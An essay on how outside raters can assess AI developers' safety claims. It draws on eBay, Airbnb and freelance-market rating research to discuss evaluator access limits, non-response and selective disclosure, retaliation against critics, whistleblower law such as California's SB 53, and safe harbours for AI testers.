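Raters usually get access to a company only if they accept limits on what they publish. CNA cites a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Evaluators often need the information that a company most wants to keep from competitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, also ask for time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole, but it means that readers may learn of a broken promise only after the company has repaired the damage.

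An evaluator's access to a company is worth less if the company controls what the evaluator publishes. Suppose readers think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and true claims always pass. Suppose also that a rater working from public documents catches 20% of false claims, while an evaluator inside the company catches 90%. A clean report from the outside rater raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to only 56%. A clean report from the inside evaluator raises it to 91% if the evaluator can publish everything, but to only 65% if the company keeps half of the bad findings out of the report. The outside rater's clean report is stronger evidence only if the company suppresses more than about 78% of the bad findings.

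With these numbers, even a fairly constrained evaluator is more useful than another reading of public documents, but readers have to know how constrained it was. If they took its report at face value, they would be 91% confident when they should be 65% confident. The right to describe restrictions is therefore almost as important as the right to publish. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they cover. Transluce will report which of its access requests OpenAI approved and declined, and how the limits on access weakened its conclusions.

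A rater's agreement also carries more weight if the rater sometimes criticises the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. But METR needs Anthropic's permission for further access, so refusing payment does not make it fully independent.

Public raters could use the work of evaluators who have inside access without having access themselves. They could grade companies on the terms they offer evaluators: who chose the evaluator, who paid, what it could see, whether the company could block the report and how many of the evaluator's requests the company refused. These facts are mostly public or soon will be, and anyone can check them against the contract or ask the evaluator. SecureBio and METR are both outside evaluators at Anthropic, but one needs approval to publish and the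 other does not. A rating that gave Anthropic equal credit for both would miss this difference, which is the most important one.

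## Who takes part, and what silence in a rating means

A rater learns only what people are willing to report, and those who report tend to differ from those who stay silent. The resulting selection bias is easiest to measure on eBay, because the company has a record of every sale, including those nobody rated.

### What eBay's scores left out

Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, compared sellers' public scores with eBay's internal data. On average, 99.3% of a seller's ratings were positive, and the median seller had 100%. A score of 98% put a seller in the bottom tenth. But buyers were less happy than these scores suggest. In October 2011 they left a negative rating on 0.39% of more than 44 million US sales and opened a formal dispute over more than 1%, although a dispute takes much more effort.

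Nosko and Tadelis suspected that many unhappy buyers leave no rating, so they built a corrected score that counts silence against the seller. It divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales. In their example, two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative one, so eBay shows 99% for both. The seller with 120 sales has a corrected score of 99/120, or 82.5%, and the seller with 150 sales has 99/150, or 66%. The average corrected score on eBay was 64%, and corrected scores varied much more between sellers than public scores did.

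A low corrected score might only mean that a seller's customers are too busy to leave ratings, so Nosko and Tadelis checked whether buyers returned to eBay. Buyers who purchased from a seller with a corrected score in the top quarter were about four percentage points more likely to use eBay again within 180 days than those who purchased from one in the bottom quarter. Buyers could not have chosen sellers by this score, because eBay doesn't show how many sales a seller has made.

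They also ran an experiment on 10% of eBay's US traffic for nearly three weeks in the winter of 2011, in which search results favoured sellers with high corrected scores. This slight change raised the average score of the sellers people bought from by only 0.7 points. Even so, 61.85% of the people who saw the altered results bought something in the following 180 days, against 61.55% of the others. Adjusting for small differences between the groups cuts the gain to about 0.1 percentage points. That gain is tiny, but it is unlikely to be due to chance because the experiment covered 12.7 million users.

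Nosko and Tadelis advised platforms to keep such a score hidden. If sellers knew that missing ratings lowered their score, they would harass buyers who hadn't left a rating, and the score would no longer measure the same thing. A public rater of AI developers can't easily follow this advice, because hiding its method would make its grades hard to trust.

### Mild disappointment goes unreported

Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, estimated how many silent buyers were unhappy. They studied 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins in 2002, when buyers and sellers could still rate each other freely. Each sale fell into one of 25 possible patterns, based on what the buyer and seller each said and who spoke first. They fitted a model to find the mix of hidden experiences and reporting habits that best reproduced the patterns and the timing of the ratings.

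The model estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied. When the seller had not yet rated them, satisfied buyers left a rating 67.7% of the time and very dissatisfied buyers 78.6% of the time, but mildly dissatisfied buyers only 2.6% of the time. Mildly dissatisfied buyers stayed silent partly because they feared a bad rating in return.

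At those rates, 1,000 buyers would leave about 545 ratings, 98% of them positive. Of the 455 who left no rating, about 200, or 44%, would be unhappy. These figures depend on a model that assumes nobody lies. The estimated rate for very dissatisfied buyers could be anywhere from about 52% to 97%, while the range for mildly dissatisfied buyers is much narrower, at 2% to 3%.

More than half of the silent buyers were therefore content, so a corrected score of 64% does not mean that 36% of customers were unhappy. The score is still useful for ranking sellers.

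Voluntary reports also seem to reveal disasters but not mediocre work. If employees of AI developers behave like coin collectors, someone who sees a faked test result may well come forward, but someone who sees a rushed test, which is presumably far more common, will probably say nothing.

Ratings can still be useful despite these problems. Bad sellers still stood out in simulations by Hui and colleagues that allowed for buyers' reluctance to report bad news. But that works if buyers are about equally reluctant with every seller. If one AI developer's staff are much more afraid to talk than another's, the company with the more frightened staff will look better.

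Dellarocas suggests that a third party could publish ratings corrected for silence, as a kind of *Consumer Reports* for reputation systems, according to *Estimating trading risks through online feedback* (2008), a summary by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business. For AI developers, the third party would first have to find out how many people had something to report.

### Paid reviews and generous ones

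The obvious way to get more reports is to pay for them, and Airbnb tried this. Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, describe an experiment at listings that had no reviews. Guests at some of these listings could earn a coupon by writing one, and guests at the others got no offer. The coupon was worth $25, according to Fradkin, in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*

The offer produced more reviews, and more negative ones, which suggests that guests who had a worse stay had been less likely to leave reviews. The listings also got more bookings for a while, but for fewer nights each, so total nights and revenue did not measurably change. Measures of how well guests and listings matched got worse. Fradkin attributes this to the paid reviews, which were more critical but tracked a listing's quality less closely than unpaid ones did.

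The same thing could happen if a rater paid companies to review the safety of their AI supplier. The rater would probably get more reviews, and harsher ones, from people who had seen little evidence about the supplier's safety. The Airbnb result shows that harsh reviews are not always more accurate than kind ones, even though they can look more honest.

People who do leave ratings may also become more generous over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers. The share of workers with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. They compared the stars with the written comments to find out whether the work had improved, and estimated that more than half of the rise in scores was inflation. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

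The marketplace had also begun asking employers for a private rating, which neither the worker nor future employers would see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. After ten months the marketplace started publishing averages of the private ratings, grouped so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. The private ratings began rising immediately. Workers couldn't easily retaliate against an employer they couldn't identify, so Filippas and colleagues think employers raised their ratings because they didn't want to hurt workers' prospects.

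The more a bad rating hurts, the less willing people are to give one, which makes it harder for ratings to have consequences. Among raters of AI developers, evaluators who work beside the people they are judging seem most likely to inflate their ratings. A panel that grades documents from a distance has less reason to be lenient, and there is no sign of inflation yet in the AI Safety Index. Its top score was 2.67 in December 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026. The institute could check for inflation by mixing an old grading sheet, with names and dates removed, in with the new ones and seeing whether its grade goes up.

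### Why silence should be bad news, and often isn't

The companies being rated can also stay silent, though in theory this should hardly matter. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a company may be unable to hide unfavorable information by saying nothing.

Suppose each company has a test result between 0 and 100, with every value equally common. A company can prove its result or say nothing, but it can't lie. If readers assume that a silent company is average, every company with more than 50 will publish, because its result is better than readers assume. Readers will then realise that the silent companies all have less than 50, and 25 on average. Now every company with more than 25 has a reason to publish, which lowers the average of the silent companies to 12.5, and so on. In the end, only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

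The argument needs several assumptions, and relaxing any of them lets some companies benefit from staying silent. If publishing hurts a company as much as losing 10 points would, perhaps by revealing secrets to rivals, companies below 20 will stay silent. A company with exactly 20 that published would be left with the equivalent of 10, which is the score readers expect of a silent company. If half of all companies never ran the test, and readers can't tell which ones, a company that ran it and scored less than about 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for one that didn't. If every company ran the test but half of the readers naively assume that silent companies have average scores, companies below 33 will stay silent.

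There is good evidence that people are naive in this way. In Jin and Kato's study, for example, buyers paid extra for cards that sellers claimed were 10s, even though the sellers could cheaply have proved the grade and hadn't. Some platforms have even counted silence as a positive rating. On Taobao, the Chinese marketplace, if the seller left a positive rating and the buyer said nothing, the platform automatically recorded a positive rating from the buyer.

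All these assumptions are far from true of AI developers. Outsiders often don't know whether a company ran a test, so they can't tell whether it is hiding a result or has none. Companies can rarely prove the results they publish, and one with a bad result can publish something vague instead. Few customers are likely to notice that a company left a question blank.

### Five answers out of nine

In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed the survey for its index to nine companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time xAI had not answered since the first edition.

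Answering the survey seems to have helped Z.ai very little. It scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, scored 0.87. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing, which is part of the governance domain, and Z.ai got an F in that domain while Alibaba Cloud got a D-. The two companies differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that answering was pointless. But the survey is only one of ten information sharing indicators, so if the experts weight them equally, it can directly add only about 0.07 to a company's overall score.

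Companies may have innocent reasons for not answering. The institute gives its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, because the law there shapes what companies disclose, and American and European habits of voluntary publication are a poor standard for judging Chinese companies. Chinese law might excuse DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, though Z.ai is also Chinese and answered. Mistral and xAI aren't Chinese, so they don't have that excuse. The institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

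OpenAI's answers illustrate the opposite problem. The reviewers criticised its late outside testing, but it was the only company to say when that testing took place relative to its own use of a model. Others may do the same or worse, but nobody could criticise them for what they had not disclosed.

Whether a company gains by answering frankly depends on how the rater scores an unanswered question. Suppose the timing of outside tests were a seventh indicator in the risk assessment domain, weighted the same as the other six. Suppose also that OpenAI averaged 2.3 on those six, which matches its C+, and got a D (1.0) on the seventh for its frank answer.

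| What OpenAI does | How the rater treats a blank | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers frankly | Does not apply | (6 × 2.3 + 1.0)/7 = 2.11 |
| Says nothing | Leaves the question out | 2.30 |
| Says nothing | Gives it an F | (6 × 2.3 + 0)/7 = 1.97 |

If the rater leaves blanks out of the score, answering honestly lowers OpenAI's score by 0.19 points. If the rater counts a blank as an F, answering honestly raises OpenAI's score by 0.14 points, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also have a C+ in this domain, would fall below OpenAI. A rater that wants answers should therefore never score a blank above the worst honest answer.

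Giving an F for a blank answer also creates problems. Companies may send back paragraphs without substance to avoid the F, so the rater has to treat an evasive answer as a blank. A company that expects an F whatever it does may stop cooperating. Some companies will have a real reason not to answer, such as protecting a secret that would help thieves.

A range would be fairer than a single number. If OpenAI had left the question blank, its score could have been anywhere from 1.97 (if the hidden answer deserved an F) to 2.54 (if it deserved an A). Publishing both figures shows readers how much depends on what the company won't disclose, without accusing anyone. But newspapers will probably print only one of them.

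### Who else could report

Companies are not the only possible witnesses to their own conduct.

| Witness | What they can observe | What they usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Users | What a released model tells them, including false or harmful answers | Tests, precautions, and rare failures that happen to other people |
| Outside testers | How the version they received behaves, and how much time and access they had | Other versions, and what the company did with their findings |
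| Employees | Whether a test took place, and what the results looked like before publication | Work in other teams, and decisions at the top |
| Business customers | Whether the company keeps its contract, reports incidents on time and answers questions | Unreleased models and internal research |

Users are the easiest to reach but know the least about safety claims. They can still report failures in ordinary use. A million users might notice a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, which a small team of testers would probably miss. But a platform that collects such reports would also have to record how many conversations went well, or the most popular model would tend to look the most dangerous.

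Business customers may be the most neglected source of evidence. A bank that has built its service on a model learns whether the developer warned it about a serious fault, and how quickly. The bank experiences the outcome itself, as eBay's buyers did when a parcel failed to arrive. Promises to customers are a small part of a developer's safety claims, but a rater could check them by asking a few hundred companies the same short list of questions.

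Employees know most about whether a company did what it said, but a rater shouldn't rely on the few who volunteer. It would do better to ask everyone in a relevant team the same question and publish how many replied. Suppose 100 people work on safety testing, 40 reply, and 36 of them (90%) say the tests took place as described. The share of the whole team who would say so could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, because nobody knows how the other 60 would have answered. If 90 reply and 81 of them (also 90%) say yes, the share must lie between 81% and 91%. Only the second result is good evidence that the tests took place as described.

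Outside testers could help a rater check a company's answers. Dellarocas and Wood learned as much as they did because both the buyer and the seller could leave feedback on each sale. A rater could likewise send the developer and its testers the same questions about access, payment and the right to publish, and compare the replies. In its 2026 survey, the institute already asks developers about their evaluators' financial and governance ties. If a developer says its testers had full access and the testers decline to comment, their silence may give readers a reason to doubt the claim.

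### Reviews from people who were never there

Opening a rating to more people also lets in impostors. In 2014, Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier measured this by comparing the same hotels' ratings on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post a review, and Expedia, where only customers who had booked through the site could. Extreme ratings were more common on TripAdvisor, particularly for hotels with competitors nearby, which suggests that hotels both praise themselves and attack their neighbours.

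Restaurants do the same. Filippas and colleagues cite a 2016 study of Yelp by Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas, who found that restaurants used fake reviews to improve their own ratings and harm their rivals', and that reviews Yelp's software marked as suspicious had become more common over time. Language models have since made it easy to write a convincing fake, so a platform can rely less on how a review reads and has to check whether the reviewer was a customer.

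Ratings of AI developers need a check that each reviewer works for the company, tested the model or holds a contract. An open website where anyone could claim to be an Anthropic engineer would be worthless, and rivals would have a motive to post on it. But each check puts off some honest people. Employees who have to prove where they work leave a record that somebody might find, and the more they fear being identified, the fewer will answer. Requiring current employment also shuts out former employees, who are often the freest to talk. An independent body could check identities and pass on only the answers, though employees would then have to trust it with their names.

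A developer can also distort a rating without false reviews, by controlling which results the public sees. The Arena leaderboard ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer, and the Future of Life Institute used it in choosing which companies to grade. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that a few large developers could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the result they liked. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the company released its Llama 4 models. The leaderboard's operators disputed the analysis. They said that any developer could submit models, and that a developer was not treated unfairly just because another submitted more.

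This is the ratings shopping that Skreta and Veldkamp modelled, on a larger scale. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average exceed the true value by about two standard deviations. In practice some versions really are better, and picking the one people prefer is a normal way to develop a product. The private tests do harm only if the score inflated by luck becomes the public one. Rescoring the chosen version with new votes after its release would remove most of the luck.

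Publishing every private result would remove the rest, and would also show how many attempts a developer needed. But developers would probably respond by submitting fewer unreleased models, or by testing them on their own staff. The same rule would be more valuable for safety tests, because passing on the ninth attempt is much weaker evidence of safety than passing on the first. But it would also give companies more reason to keep outside testers away until they were sure of passing.

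## Retaliation against those who give bad ratings, and protection from it

People often keep a bad experience to themselves because the party they would criticise can hurt them. For years, an eBay seller could retaliate against a buyer who left a bad rating by giving the buyer one in return. eBay recorded who rated whom and when, so economists could measure how often sellers retaliated and which rule changes stopped them.

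### Who goes second

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) analysed about 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. Each rating became public immediately. Sellers rated 51.4% of the buyers who had not yet rated them and 87.4% of those who had. The difference was much smaller for buyers, who rated 68.4% of the sellers who had not yet rated them and 74.1% of those who had.

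Sellers' ratings also depended on who rated first. The correlation between the two sides' ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation on the same scale as Spearman's, was 0.348 when the buyer rated second and 0.884 when the seller did. A sale that goes wrong can leave both sides unhappy, which would explain some agreement, but not why the ratings agreed so much more closely when the seller had already seen the buyer's. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own took a median of 0.77 days, compared with 2.98 days for those who left a negative rating after receiving a positive one.

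The buyer and seller rated each other in about 460,000 of the sales. In 8,163 of these, the buyer left a neutral or negative rating, or one that was later withdrawn, and in 60% of those cases the seller did the same. When the buyer left a positive rating, the seller complained in fewer than one in a thousand sales.

Buyers seem to have understood the risk of retaliation. In more than 70% of the cases where an unhappy buyer got a positive rating, the buyer had waited for the seller to rate first. Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the sales that both sides rated, yet Bolton and colleagues think the threat distorted the ratings as a whole, because other unhappy buyers waited or said nothing. The number of critics a company has punished is therefore a poor estimate of how many others kept quiet out of fear.

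### Hiding the ratings, or letting only one side rate

Reciprocal rating also had a benefit. Sellers encouraged buyers to leave ratings by promising a positive one in return, so buyers rated ordinary, successful sales too. A rule that ended all reciprocal rating might leave eBay with far fewer ratings.

Bolton and colleagues, who were advising eBay, compared two designs. Under double-blind feedback, neither side sees the other's rating until both have rated or the deadline has passed, so nobody can answer a bad rating with another. But a seller who expects a bad rating can keep it hidden until the deadline by not rating the buyer, and go on cheating others in the meantime. Under one-sided feedback, only the buyer rates, so the seller cannot retaliate with a bad rating, but there is no record of bad buyers. The team's own design kept the open two-way ratings and added a detailed rating of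 the seller that the seller could not answer.

A laboratory experiment in Cologne tested both designs with 192 students, who traded for 60 rounds. In each round, three students bid for a good. A fourth, the seller, saw the price and chose what quality to deliver, from 0% to 100%, with better quality costing the seller more. Payment was automatic, so sellers had no honest reason to complain about a buyer, and any negative rating from a seller was retaliation.

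| | Open ratings | Double-blind | Open ratings plus a rating the seller can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Agreement between the two sides' ordinary ratings (tau) | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain in the total value of trade | | 16% | 27% |

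For the same quality of goods, buyers gave harsher ratings under both new designs, mainly when the quality was middling. This made the ratings more useful. Under the old rules, trusting a seller paid off only if the seller's score was at least 6, while under either new design a score of 1 was enough. The 16% gain from double-blind ratings could easily be due to chance, but the 27% gain from one-sided ratings probably isn't. The experiment also had no dishonest buyers, which makes one-sided ratings look better, and no way for sellers to delay bad ratings, which makes double-blind ratings look better.

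Evidence from real markets supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. The programming marketplace RentACoder switched to double-blind ratings in 2005. Across 192,392 transactions, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from an average of 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating hardly changed and programmers received fewer ratings. On MercadoLivre, eBay's double-blind site in Brazil, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn, against 1.4% on eBay's American site, and buyers left ratings about as often as elsewhere. Brazil's postal service may explain some of the complaints. Amazon's German site in effect let only buyers rate. According to a small survey of sellers, they rated about 41% of sales, roughly half the rate on eBay.

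eBay chose the added rating and introduced it in spring 2007. Buyers could give sellers one to five stars on four questions, such as how accurately they had described the item. Sellers saw only averages, and only after at least ten ratings. Some buyers used this cover immediately. About 15% of those who gave a seller the lowest average in the new ratings still left a positive open rating, and in only 0.4% of these cases did the seller hit back with a negative one. When equally unhappy buyers left a negative open rating, sellers retaliated 46.8% of the time.

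### eBay takes away the seller's weapon

In May 2008 eBay barred sellers from giving buyers anything but positive ratings. It explained in an announcement that buyers were "more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback", and that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users from July 2006 to July 2009 to see whether sellers behaved better once buyers could complain freely. They measured conduct with the anonymous star ratings, which the 2008 rule did not change. The average rating rose by 0.058 stars from about 4.71. Ratings on eBay vary so little that this is about 30% of the standard deviation across sellers. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.09 stars and the others by 0.03. Sellers did not leave the site any faster than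 before, so Klein and colleagues concluded that most of the poorly rated ones had made more effort. They compared the same sellers before and after the change, so anything else that happened in those months could have contributed.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, also found that quality on eBay improved after the 2008 change, but they attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to poor sellers leaving or losing market share. The two results are closer than they look, because a poor seller who stays but sells less counts towards this estimate but not as an exit in the earlier study. There are so few leading AI developers that an improvement would have to come mostly from developers behaving better.

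Airbnb could not copy eBay because hosts need to warn one another about guests who damage their homes. Until 2014, each review appeared as soon as its author submitted it. Airbnb then tested publishing the host's and guest's reviews together, once both were submitted or two weeks after checkout, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*.

*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that reviews with negative text became 12% more common among guests and 17% more common among hosts. One-star ratings of hosts by guests fell by 31%, because guests could no longer retaliate against hosts who had criticised them. More people left reviews, apparently because they were curious about what the other side had written. The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation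 Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) found that the more honest reviews did not reduce adverse selection, in which bad listings crowd out good ones. Removing the fear of retaliation may do little if the ratings barely change.

### Ratings that both sides agree to withdraw

From 2004 to 2008, an eBay buyer and seller could agree to withdraw their ratings of each other. The rule was meant to let a seller fix a problem and then have the buyer withdraw the bad rating. But it also made retaliation more useful, because a seller who had left a negative rating could offer to withdraw it in exchange. One columnist advised sellers to leave a negative rating before contacting the buyer, since it gave them "leverage in further negotiations".

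Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, examined 573,567 eBay sales from June 2007. About 16% of buyers' negative ratings were gone four months later, some for reasons other than an agreed withdrawal, such as a claim that the buyer had never paid. Sellers who had retaliated with a negative rating of their own asked for a withdrawal in 39% of cases, compared with 16% for sellers who had left no rating. But retaliating did not make buyers more likely to agree.

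In a laboratory, the team could see who had actually cheated. Buyers chose whether to pay and sellers chose the quality. Each then rated the other and could make amends afterwards. In some sessions, a buyer and seller could also agree to cancel their negative ratings, which then became positive.

| | No withdrawal | Withdrawal by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who paid at first | 80% | 57% |
| Average quality at first | 43% | 33% |
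| Sales where both sides left a negative rating at first | 14% | 47% |
| Buyers who never paid but ended up with a positive rating | 5% | 50% |
| Sellers who delivered under 40% quality but ended up with a positive rating | 2% | 48% |
| Sales where both ratings were positive in the end | 64% | 67% |

The option to withdraw made people behave worse and complain more, then removed most of the evidence. An outsider could not have noticed this from the final ratings, which looked about as good as in the market without withdrawals (last row). Buyers who had paid mostly refused to withdraw a negative rating unless the seller had made amends, even when refusing meant keeping a bad rating themselves. In a separate market where only buyers left ratings, the option did almost no harm, because sellers had no ratings of buyers to withdraw in exchange.

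*Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets* (Bolton, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) tested a small rule change that repaired most of the damage. Both sides had to agree to reopen the ratings, but each then decided separately whether to change the rating it had given. Withdrawing a rating therefore no longer guaranteed a withdrawal in return. Only 7% of buyers who never paid kept a positive rating, and 88% of buyers paid at first, more than in the market with no withdrawals.

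Raters of AI developers face a similar problem when they settle their findings with a company before publishing. The company can end their access, decline to renew a contract or involve its lawyers, though it can't rate them back. A rater that softens a finding to keep its access has made the same kind of deal as the eBay buyer who withdrew a complaint to clear his own name. Readers couldn't tell, because the final report would look like one on a company that had behaved well.

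A rater should therefore let the company respond but never bargain with it. The company can send corrections with evidence, and the rater alone decides whether they are right. Access should have a fixed term, agreed before there are any findings, so that the company can't offer to extend it in exchange for changes. If the company fixes the problem, the rater can report the breach and the repair together. The contracts that Apollo Research and METR have signed, which limit the company mostly to protecting secrets, go some way towards this. Publishing a list of the changes made after the company saw the draft would go further and have very little downside. Where a change protected a secret, the rater could say so without giving the details.

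### What AI developers can do to their critics

AI developers control things that their critics need, so they can retaliate against a bad rating without giving one in return. Double-blind ratings would therefore offer critics little protection.

| Critic | What the company can do | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and former employees | Dismiss them, withhold shares, enforce an agreement not to criticise | OpenAI's exit agreements, until 2024 | California's SB 53, and the company's own policy |
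| Outside testers | Close accounts, end early access, threaten to sue | Midjourney's ban on an artist, reported in 2024 | A safe harbour, if the company has adopted one |
| Watchdog groups | Sue, or demand documents through a court | OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits, 2025 | Judges, and laws against suits meant to punish speech |

The exit agreements became public in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause on shares, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company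 soon released former staff from the promise. As on eBay, the threat could deter criticism without anyone carrying it out. For several years, outsiders may have wrongly taken former employees' silence to mean that they had no complaints.

In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained terms similar to OpenAI's, and told the people affected that it would not enforce them. In its safety policy that October, it promised not to use such clauses to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to keep the clauses themselves secret.

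In March 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a memoir that was highly critical of the company's leaders. Meta went to arbitration and won an emergency order that barred her from promoting the book, on the ground that when she left in 2017 she had agreed not to disparage the company. A British member of parliament later said that she faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations, and said that she had signed the agreement voluntarily and had not had to pay any penalty. The book was mostly about matters other than AI, but the case gives employees who doubt Meta's safety tests a reason to keep quiet.

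### Laws and policies that protect employees

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the strongest American legal protection written specifically for AI. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees, or silencing them by contract, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. An employee who reports a faked test of a model's ability to help build weapons could therefore be protected even if nobody was in danger yet.

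SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a faked test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with power over the employee or authority to investigate, but not reports to a newspaper or a rater. Kokotajlo wanted to keep his right to criticise OpenAI in public, which SB 53 would not clearly have protected.

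Proving retaliation can also be difficult, because a company usually has another reason to offer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said that he had upset managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Under SB 53, if the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The company also has to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

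Raters could still benefit from the law indirectly, because from 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about what employees have disclosed. But if the information is combined so heavily that readers can't tell one company from another, the report will show that false claims exist without damaging the reputations of the companies that made them.

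The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It went to a Senate committee, and neither chamber had passed it by the end of that year. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial danger even if the company had broken no law, which matters because many safety claims are voluntary and breaking one is often legal. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor and win reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. But it too protects only reports to officials and managers, so the public would learn of a broken promise only if an official or manager disclosed it.

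European law comes closer to protecting raters. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules from August 2026, also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. It covers contractors and job applicants too. But it applies only to breaches of the law, so it offers little to someone who reveals that a company has quietly abandoned a voluntary promise.

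A company's own whistleblowing policy is useful if a manager is hiding something that the company's leaders would want to fix. If the leaders are the problem, the employee has to trust an investigator who works for them. In 2024 OpenAI published a policy that lets staff raise concerns anonymously through a hotline and promises not to retaliate. A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no other company in its index that had published its policy in full. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel, to send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and to report to their directors every quarter.

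A published policy is also a safety claim, and outsiders can't check whether the company follows it. The institute's reviewers found that several companies' records did not match their policies. Developers could make this easier to check by publishing how many reports they receive each year, how many turn out to be right and how long each takes to resolve. If a company with thousands of staff received no reports, that would suggest that people do not trust the reporting channel.

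### Testers and their accounts

Outside testers often have to break a developer's terms of use to do their work. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, for example, a researcher has to ask it, and the company's systems may then close the researcher's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that this discourages honest research, and proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts, or would at least let independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers and give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support.

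Reid Southen's case best fits the proposal. Southen, a film artist, and the scientist Gary Marcus reported in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce frames from famous films. Midjourney closed Southen's accounts while he was investigating. It also changed its terms to warn users that it might pursue them for the cost of infringing someone's copyright. A technical safe harbour would have kept his accounts open if Midjourney had adopted one, but companies with something to hide have the least reason to adopt one.

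Large developers already had safe harbours for people who look for ordinary security holes, but Longpre and colleagues noted that Anthropic and Meta kept sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This is like letting an eBay seller decide whether a buyer's complaint was honest. An outside panel would be a better judge, and readers would have reason to wonder why a company refused one.

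Progress since then has been slow and mostly voluntary. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' problems came from terms of use rather than that law. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and a way to send one report to every company affected. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security holes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt.

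None of this protects a tester's early access, which matters most for checking claims about unreleased models. A company has no duty to give anyone early access, and if it doesn't invite a critical tester back, nobody can prove it was retaliation. Raters can at least make any pattern visible by publishing each year which testers a company used, which it dropped, and what the dropped testers had last reported.

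### Subpoenas and lawsuits against watchdogs

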